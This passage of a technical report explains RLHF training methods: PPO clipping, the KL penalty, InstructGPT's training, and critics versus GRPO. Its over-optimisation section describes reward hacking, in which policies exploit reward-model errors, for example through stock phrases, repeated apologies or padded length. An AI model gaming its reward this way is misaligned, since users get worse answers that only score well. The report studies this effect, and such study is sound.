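| −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 | None |
| −0.5 | 1.4 | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.70 | Pushes it down |

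If the objective used only the clipped term, a good token whose probability had fallen too far would receive no correction. Software usually minimises the negative of the objective, so it takes a maximum where the formula has a minimum, which confuses people who read the code (Lambert, 2026, *Q&A 1*, course notes).

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the limit, but an update for another token can still push it past, because all tokens share the same parameters. A limit on the ratio also treats rare and common tokens very differently. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 is well past the limit, although almost no probability has moved, while another can go from 0.80 to 0.95 without reaching it. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert describes newer methods that address this. One of them, DPPO, estimates how far the policy's distribution has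 moved and ignores tokens where it has moved too far.

The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best version that used a penalty. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because of a very bad result on one task. The experiment shows that some limit on updates helps, but the policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, so the best limit for a language model could be quite different.

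### The KL penalty and its optimum

PPO's clip compares the policy with the version that wrote the current batch. Hundreds of small steps can still take the policy a long way from where it started. RLHF therefore usually adds a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The full objective is

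$$\max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\ \text{from}\ \pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from what happens without it. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. This is true even if the reward model is perfect. A chatbot trained to that point would give everyone who asked for a poem the same poem.

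With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. We can check the formula by taking its logarithm and substituting it into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy affects only the second term, which reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. Direct preference optimisation starts from the same formula.

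Suppose the reference model has three possible letters of condolence. It writes a plain one 90% of the time, a warmer one 9% of the time and a string of stock phrases 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, because it badly overrates stock phrases. The best policy then depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Plain letter (score 0) | Warmer letter (score 1) | Stock phrases (score 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
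| 10 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

If $\beta$ is too large, the policy barely learns from the reward, and if it is too small, the policy collapses onto whatever scores highest, including responses the reward model wrongly scores highly. No value of $\beta$ in this example makes the policy favor the warmer letter most, because the penalty limits the effect of a wrong score but cannot correct it.

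Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They argue that the KL term explains why the method works, since reinforcement learning degenerates without it, while other ways of approaching a target distribution work well. More recent practice casts doubt on the claim that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL term. According to Lambert, the recipes for the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty. Lambert also shows a run of about a million episodes on a 7-billion-parameter model with $\beta=0$, in which the verifiable reward climbed steadily and the KL divergence rose, then fluctuated without growing out of control.

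These are mostly runs with verifiable rewards, where the theory predicts less harm. Every correct answer gets the same reward, so a policy that puts all its probability on correct answers can still vary its wording. Training also stops long before the optimum. The penalty still has some effect. In work on agents that use a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they left it out of the final recipe.

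Some developers adjust $\beta$ during training instead of keeping it constant. Lambert describes a controller, used in early work on RLHF for language models, that raised $\beta$ by up to 2% per step when the KL divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same distance from the reference, which made them easier to compare.

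### InstructGPT's third step

In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, an episode was one customer's prompt and one answer. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the slot machine, because each episode has one choice and one reward. The policy wrote 512 answers per batch. PPO split them into eight groups of 64 and made one update on each group before moving to a new batch, for a total of about 4,000 updates over the run. The clip limit was 0.2. Every ratio was exactly 1 for the first group in each batch, so clipping could only affect updates from the second group onwards.

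The KL penalty applied at each token, with $\beta=0.02$, while the reward model's score came only at the end of the answer. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the SFT model gave it 0.3, the penalty was $0.02\times\log 2$, or about 0.014. A hundred such tokens would lower the reward by about 1.4 points. When the policy gave a token a lower probability than the SFT model did, the term became a small bonus. These terms add up to $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the whole answer, and the average of this sum over answers is the penalty in the objective.

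A $\beta$ of 0.02 is a weak constraint. At the optimum, a one-point lead in reward over another answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. This factor is less extreme than it looks, because long answers have tiny probabilities (a hundred tokens at one half each give about $8\times10^{-31}$). Still, the optimum is probably much further from the SFT model than the policy got in 256,000 episodes. Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated the answers poorly when $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and that the best results were at around 0.01 to 0.02.

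Reinforcement learning also made the policy worse at things it could already do. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.8 with examples in its prompt, and the version trained with PPO scored 52.0. Scores on other tests, including French-to-English translation, fell too. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that it would encourage people to use more capable but less aligned models.

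Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes in the original pretraining task. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\ \text{from}\ \pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\ \mathbb{E}_{z\ \text{from pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

with $\gamma=27.8$ and eight pretraining examples for every episode. This roughly doubled the training time. The SQuADv2 score recovered to 69.9. On DROP, a test of reasoning about a passage, it went from 27.8 to 33.3, still short of GPT-3's 35.3. A stronger KL penalty was not a substitute. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a coefficient a hundred times larger did not restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty only measures changes in answers to the training prompts, whereas the pretraining text covers nearly everything the model had learned. The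 name InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

### What InstructGPT's results compare

OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples that encouraged it to follow instructions. The SFT models ranked between prompted GPT-3 and the models trained with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Contractors who had supplied no training data showed similar preferences.

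On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarisation, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time, the SFT model 27% and InstructGPT 69%. However, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on truthfulness.

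Reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about twelve times the 4.9 used for SFT but less than 2% of the 3,640 used for pretraining.

The 85% figure measures the effect of the whole procedure, although it is sometimes cited as evidence for reinforcement learning. GPT-3 had received neither demonstrations nor comparisons. The SFT model is a closer comparison, but it still differs from InstructGPT in several ways. InstructGPT used rankings for 33,000 prompts on top of the demonstrations, and much more computation. Its reinforcement learning prompts all came from customers, as did most of the test prompts, while contractors wrote 89% of the SFT prompts. Reinforcement learning also started from a different supervised model, trained on the demonstrations for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in, whereas the SFT baseline trained for 16 passes.

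A fair test of the two methods would need at least one more model. OpenAI could have paid contractors to spend as many hours writing more demonstrations as they spent ranking answers, then trained a larger SFT model. It could also have used the reward model to pick the best of several answers and trained on those with SFT, which would have separated the value of the human rankings from that of the policy gradient. Without such controls, InstructGPT shows that comparisons followed by reinforcement learning improved on a particular SFT model, but not which method improves a model more per label, episode or unit of computation.

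### Over-optimisation

Training against a reward model for long enough can make answers worse while their scores keep rising. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept apologising because apologies inflated its reward, and training collapsed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or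 best-of-$n$ sampling, and scored its answers with the gold model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted separately for each method, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

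For a hypothetical case with $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a gain of 1.8 when $d\approx4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. The gain falls to zero at a divergence of about 150. The researchers proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

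Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further before its answers got worse. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The proxy makes two kinds of error. The first is ordinary noise. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, an answer that the proxy puts 2 points above average has an expected gold score only 1 point above average, because noise accounts for half of its lead. Noise like this shrinks the gains but cannot turn them into losses. The second kind of error occurs on answers unlike the proxy's training data, and Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to this. For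 example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the policy may keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop diverging sooner, much like ending the run early. This doesn't necessarily contradict InstructGPT's poor ratings at $\beta=0$, because OpenAI compared policies at the end of a training run, when one without a penalty may have gone well past its peak quality, while Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence from the initial policy. They caution that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

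Their setup leaves out errors in the labels, because it defines the gold model's labels as correct. Real labels can differ from what people want, for example when a rater prefers an answer that only looks correct.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons from the updated policy and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. Each extra round should therefore add less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds with PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank each round as the reward models improved, but for most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained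 after four. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was also safer, because policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

Newer training methods have not eliminated over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning curve to methods that have no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These models did better than answer-only models on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation,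 which is one reason developers who use them can drop the KL penalty.

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear rule for how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain cannot exceed

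$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With plenty of comparisons, a divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, and a divergence of 8 allows at most 4. Once the divergence $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, increasing it further cannot raise the limit on the gain and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

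Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, while growth with $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fitted about equally well. If gains were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the best achievable gain by only about 11%. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, using best-of-$n$ and the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. They did not train a policy, so PPO could fall short of these gains. Nobody has yet checked the rule against human preferences.

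## The critic and whether it is needed

PPO needs a baseline for every token. In InstructGPT it came from a critic, a second network that trains alongside the policy. Researchers call this arrangement actor-critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the tokens, and the critic predicts how well the answer will turn out. The quantity it tries to predict is the value function,

$$V^\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r\mid s_t\,]$$

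where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$, $r$ is the reward still to come, and the average covers all the ways the policy $\pi$ might finish the answer. With a pass/fail reward, the value is the chance that the answer will end up correct.

Suppose a policy gets 17 × 24 right 70% of the time. Before it writes anything, the value is 0.7. After it writes "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68", only the addition is left, and the value might be 0.98. If it writes "58" instead of "68", the value might drop to 0.05, the chance that it later corrects the error. A critic that predicted these values would locate the mistake at "58", whereas a final reward of 0 shows only that the answer was wrong.

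### Three things called a critic

In the literature on language models, "critic" can mean a value function, a reward model that scores finished answers, or a model that writes critiques of answers. This report uses the term only for the value function.

A reward model defines the goal of training, so if it overrates stock phrases in letters of condolence, the policy learns to write them. A critic only predicts the reward. If it makes the same mistake, its predictions for those letters exceed the rewards that follow, and its next updates correct them. When the critic is used only as a baseline, its errors make the gradient noisier but add no bias, because its prediction does not depend on the next token.

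The value of an unfinished answer also depends on which policy will finish it. Half a proof might have a value of 0.9 for a strong policy and 0.1 for a weak one, while a reward model gives the finished proof the same score whichever policy wrote it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5 could predict the success of an 8-billion-parameter policy from its partial solutions to maths problems. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt included the policy's size and average success rate. A much smaller model trained on the policy's actual results had an error of 0.051. GPT-5 was presumably better at mathematics, but it had less information about how this policy would continue.

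The reward model and the critic are easy to confuse in InstructGPT because Ouyang and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model's parameters. This was convenient, since the two networks' outputs should nearly agree at the end of an answer. During PPO, the reward model stayed fixed while the critic kept changing as the policy changed.

A critique-writing model produces text, such as "the second multiplication is wrong", that a person or a policy can use to revise an answer, and it does not have to predict any reward.

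### From predictions to advantages

The critic's predictions become advantages by way of the temporal-difference error, which measures how much the prediction changed when the policy added a token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and the value after the last token is zero. With a pass/fail test, $r_t$ is zero until the last token. InstructGPT also included each token's KL penalty in $r_t$. The general formula multiplies $V(s_{t+1})$ by a discount factor, which is normally set to 1 in language model training.

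Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from a token onwards, with less weight on later ones:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{\ell=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{\ell}\,\delta_{t+\ell}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the total reward from that token on (the full return) minus $V(s_t)$. At $\lambda=0$ only the token's own error remains, so the critic's next prediction is used in place of the eventual reward. Using one prediction to evaluate another is called bootstrapping.

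In this example, a three-token answer ends with a reward of 0. The critic predicts a reward of 0.5 before the first token, 0.8 before the second and 0.2 before the third. The last row of the table shows a method without a critic, which subtracts the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, here 0.5, from the answer's reward.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
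| Full return ($\lambda=1$) | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| In between ($\lambda=0.5$) | −0.05 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| One-step bootstrapping ($\lambda=0$) | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Group average | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One-step bootstrapping gives the first token +0.3 because the token raised the predicted chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. Full returns give it +0.5 if the answer succeeds and −0.5 if it fails. If the critic is right, 80% of answers that reach this point succeed, so full returns also average +0.3. But in a single answer, they can penalize the token because of bad luck later on. One-step bootstrapping removes that luck, so it has lower variance.

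If the critic is wrong and the true value after the first token is 0.5, the token made no difference. Full returns give the token +0.5 and −0.5 equally often, which averages to zero, but one-step bootstrapping still gives it +0.3 every time. This is bias, and collecting more answers does not reduce it. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore reduces variance but adds bias.

For long answers, training relies heavily on the critic even when $\lambda$ is as high as 0.95. The weight on the final reward for a token 100 positions from the end is then $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, so the learning signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions.

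### Why many developers dropped the critic

A critic takes a lot of memory. PPO for RLHF can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that RLHF for language models does not need the critic. Actor-critic methods were developed in robotics and games, where the policy starts from random parameters and its gradients are extremely noisy. RLHF starts from a model that already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so there should be less variance to remove and less reason to accept the bias a critic introduces.

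To test this, Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue with $\lambda$ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward fell with each reduction in $\lambda$. They then compared several methods on two datasets of human preferences, with GPT-4 judging the answers against reference answers from the datasets:

| Method | Use of a critic | Summaries, Pythia model | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
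|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Baseline and bootstrapping | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | None | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Leave-one-out, four answers | None | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, treats the whole answer as one action. Here its baseline was the average of all rewards so far in training. REINFORCE did about as well as the vanilla policy gradient, which uses a critic to learn a baseline that varies from token to token, so the critic added little even without bootstrapping.

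The leave-one-out method generates $k$ answers to each prompt and uses the other answers' average reward as the baseline:

$$\hat A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each failure has a baseline of one third and an advantage of −1/3. The baseline is an unbiased estimate of the value at the start of the answer. It requires no trained network, but the policy has to generate several answers per prompt. With two answers, this method still beat PPO in all three comparisons.

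PPO did worse than the other methods on Llama, but its run may have partly collapsed, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for the four-answer method. Answers were also short in every condition, which leaves little room for a critic to help.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses nearly the same baseline. It subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the answer itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

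$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

The same four rewards average 0.25. Subtracting this average gives 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure, exactly three quarters of the leave-one-out advantages, so the average gradient still points in the right direction. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives 1.73 and −0.58. This division changes how much each prompt counts, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. Both versions give every token in an answer the same advantage, and both give zero when all the rewards in a group are equal.

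DeepSeek then used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, whose strong results on reasoning problems made the method popular. Open-source developers largely abandoned critics afterwards to save memory, simplify their code and avoid unreliable value predictions, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, found that research concentrated on critic-free methods that learn from full returns, with little work on bootstrapping.

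Giving every token the same credit works surprisingly well on long answers, partly because misplaced credit tends to cancel out over many answers. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose another reason in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*. A transformer's attention connects later tokens to earlier ones, so computing the gradient at a late token also passes a signal back to the model's internal state at earlier positions. They prove that this signal matches the gradient of the value function in an idealised model where smooth quantities replace discrete tokens. For real text the match is approximate, and the bound on the error grows as the policy's choices become less certain. Their theory covers both PPO and GRPO, so it doesn't show whether adding a critic helps.

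### Making critics more accurate

Several groups returned to critics in 2026 because they thought the usual ones predicted success poorly. Shan and colleagues tested this by freezing an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy and training conventional critics, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the policy's success from partial solutions. For reference values, they had the policy finish each partial solution several times and averaged the results. Larger critics were barely more accurate than small ones, and at every size the error varied sharply among ten runs with different random seeds.

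They suggest that the cause is the critic's single pass through the network, which allows the same number of sequential steps however hard the problem is. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, theory indicates that computing the value for some families of problems takes more steps than any single pass can provide. This is a worst-case result and does not show that ordinary maths solutions are that hard to evaluate.

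Their alternative, a generative critic, writes out its reasoning and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. It learns first from reasoning written by GPT-5, then by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its prediction rescaled to between 0 and 1. Although it writes text about the answer, it is a value function because it predicts a particular policy's chance of success.

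Generative critics were more accurate than conventional ones at every size, and they improved with size. When choosing the best of eight possible next segments of a solution, the generative critic was right 33% of the time and the conventional one 20%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The effect on the policy was smaller. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the policy trained with the generative critic scored 51.9%, against 50.4% with a conventional critic and 50.2% with GRPO, and it did not come first on every benchmark. The generative critic also uses about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO. Shan and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for this, but they report the improvement per training step, and GRPO could have used the same computation to generate more answers.

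Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a more specific fault, which they call value flattening. They stopped answers at 19 intermediate points and had the policy finish the answer from each point at least 128 times. The true chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's prediction hardly changed. The critic's predictions separated good answers from bad ones overall but didn't show where an answer had gone wrong. If the critic were completely flat, PPO with $\lambda=1$ would give every token in an answer the same advantage, as GRPO does, while still having to train a second network.

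Part of the problem is the critic's training target. When only the final reward $R$ counts, every position in an answer has the same target, and the squared error splits into two terms:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2$$

where $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction. For the earlier predictions of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 with a final reward of 0, the terms are 0.25 and 0.06. A critic that predicted 0.5 throughout would have a lower loss on this answer, even if 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 were the true values. This does not make flattening inevitable. Over enough answers, the true values still minimise the average squared error, because 80% of the answers that pass through a state worth 0.8 really do succeed. But training sees only a small sample of the possible continuations, and the penalty on variation acts on every answer.

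Li and colleagues also point out that neighbouring positions share nearly all their text. Their gradients are therefore almost the same, so training on every position repeats similar updates thousands of times, which pulls neighbouring predictions together.

Their remedy is to train the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth near the end of long answers. The critic still makes predictions at every token. On seven maths benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 45.6%, compared with 37.6% for standard PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter policy gained less, averaging 50.5% compared with 48.5% for PPO and 47.9% for GRPO, and it did worse than both on one of the seven benchmarks.

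Training the critic on three randomly chosen positions gave 36.6%, slightly below standard PPO, so using fewer positions did not help by itself. This is evidence against the penalty on variation being the main explanation, and it suggests that spacing matters more. The critic's error fell by 36%, 11% and 21%, but Li and colleagues measured it at the same 30%, 60% and 90% points where they had trained the critic, so accuracy elsewhere in the answer may have improved less.

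### Explained variance as a test

A developer could decide whether to use a critic by measuring how much of the variation in rewards it predicts. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use explained variance for this:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r-\hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)}$$

Suppose half of the answers succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, so the variance of the reward is 0.25. A critic that predicts 0.8 for the successes and 0.2 for the failures has errors of ±0.2. Their variance is 0.04, so the explained variance (EV) is 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84. A critic that always predicts 0.5 has an EV of 0. One that predicts 0 or 1 at random has an EV of −1, because subtracting its predictions from the rewards doubles the variance.

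Pan and colleagues show that the sign of EV depends on a simple comparison. If the critic's errors are independent of the luck in how answers turn out, then

$$\text{EV}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{value}}-\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{value}}+\sigma^2_{\text{luck}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{value}}$ is the variance of the true values across states and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of the critic's errors. When EV is positive, subtracting the critic's prediction removes more noise than subtracting a constant average. When EV is negative, the critic adds noise.

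Critics tend to be worst at the start of training. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, EV stayed low for roughly the first 150 steps, and the policy's gradients were unusually large. Training the critic alone for 200 steps first made the policy improve faster. Adding random noise to a well-trained critic slowed the policy's improvement, and enough noise made performance collapse, so a bad critic can itself harm the policy's learning.

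The paper's method, EVPO, uses the critic when EV is positive and a group average otherwise. With a 3-billion-parameter model, EVPO solved 60% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. With the same model, it reached 68% on a slippery maze called FrozenLake, compared with 61% for PPO and 23% for GRPO. On maths problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model, EVPO scored 42%, PPO 37% and GRPO 38%. These are the best scores from each run's validation tests, on 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the smaller differences may partly be noise. EVPO keeps the critic in memory even when it isn't using it.

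A critic with a higher EV does not always produce a better policy. Wei and colleagues compared an ordinary critic for maths problems with one that could also read the reference answer and a worked solution. At the last token, the informed critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards and the ordinary one 53%, yet the policies trained with them differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on held-out problems. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of an answer, and the informed critic's advantage may have come after most of the important choices had been made. EV can help detect a harmful critic, but it does not reliably predict how much a good one will improve the policy.

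### Why the batch size matters

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size, meaning the number of episodes used for each update. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy objective and started from the same model, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages.

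The reason to expect batch size to matter is that averaging more episodes reduces variance but not bias. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an update points in the direction of the true policy gradient as

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the right direction, and 0 means an unrelated one. $B$ is the batch size. The alignment $c$ is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach, and bias lowers $c$. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a one-episode estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

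If, for illustration, PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, and GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$, then with 100 episodes per update the cosines are 0.24 for PPO and 0.16 for GRPO. With 10,000 episodes, they are 0.76 and 0.85. PPO has the higher cosine up to about 4,300 episodes because it has less noise. Beyond that, GRPO's is higher because PPO's bias remains as the noise averages out.

Longer episodes should move the crossing point to larger batches. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate from one episode is the reward times the sum of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over its $H$ actions, which for a language model are tokens. Each term averages zero given everything before it, so terms for different actions are uncorrelated and their expected squared lengths simply add up. If none of these exceeds $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, then

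$$\text{variance}\le C\,H$$

A single reward multiplies a sum that gains random terms as the episode gets longer, so the upper bound on the noise grows in proportion to the episode length $H$. If the true gradient does not shrink with length, the upper bound on $\nu$ also grows at most in proportion to $H$. The actual values may be lower, and the bounds apply only to the plain estimate, without PPO's bootstrapping or GRPO's group average.

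Wei and colleagues measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. As episodes lengthened from 5 to 25 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 447 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 1,949 to 4,032 for the robot. This growth was not linear. The policies had only a few thousand parameters, and Wei and colleagues did not make the same measurement for language models.

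The training results mostly followed the theory. On the pendulum, GRPO started to outperform a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic at a batch size of 4 for 5-action episodes, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200. When PPO relied less on its critic, GRPO often only matched it. On the robot with 200-action episodes, GRPO still did worse than these versions of PPO at the largest batch size.

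For language models, the researchers used maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter model and computer tasks in a terminal with a 4-billion-parameter one. An episode in the terminal could run to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. They adjusted $\lambda$ to each episode's length so that the final reward kept a minimum weight in the first token's advantage, close to zero, about 14% or about 51%. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent:

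| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, weight near 0 | PPO, weight 14% | PPO, weight 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On maths, the critic's benefit had nearly disappeared by a batch size of 64, and by 1,024, relying heavily on the critic lowered performance by two points. On the longer terminal tasks, PPO was still well ahead at a batch size of 512. The two settings differ in much more than length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length.

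### What a critic saves

In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 episodes per update scored 33.8%, about the same as GRPO's 32.9% with 512. Each run had 200 updates, so PPO used 25,600 episodes and GRPO 102,400. Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO took 91 GPU-hours and GRPO 342. Generating episodes takes about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on these tasks, so a critic that makes each episode more informative can easily save more compute than it uses.

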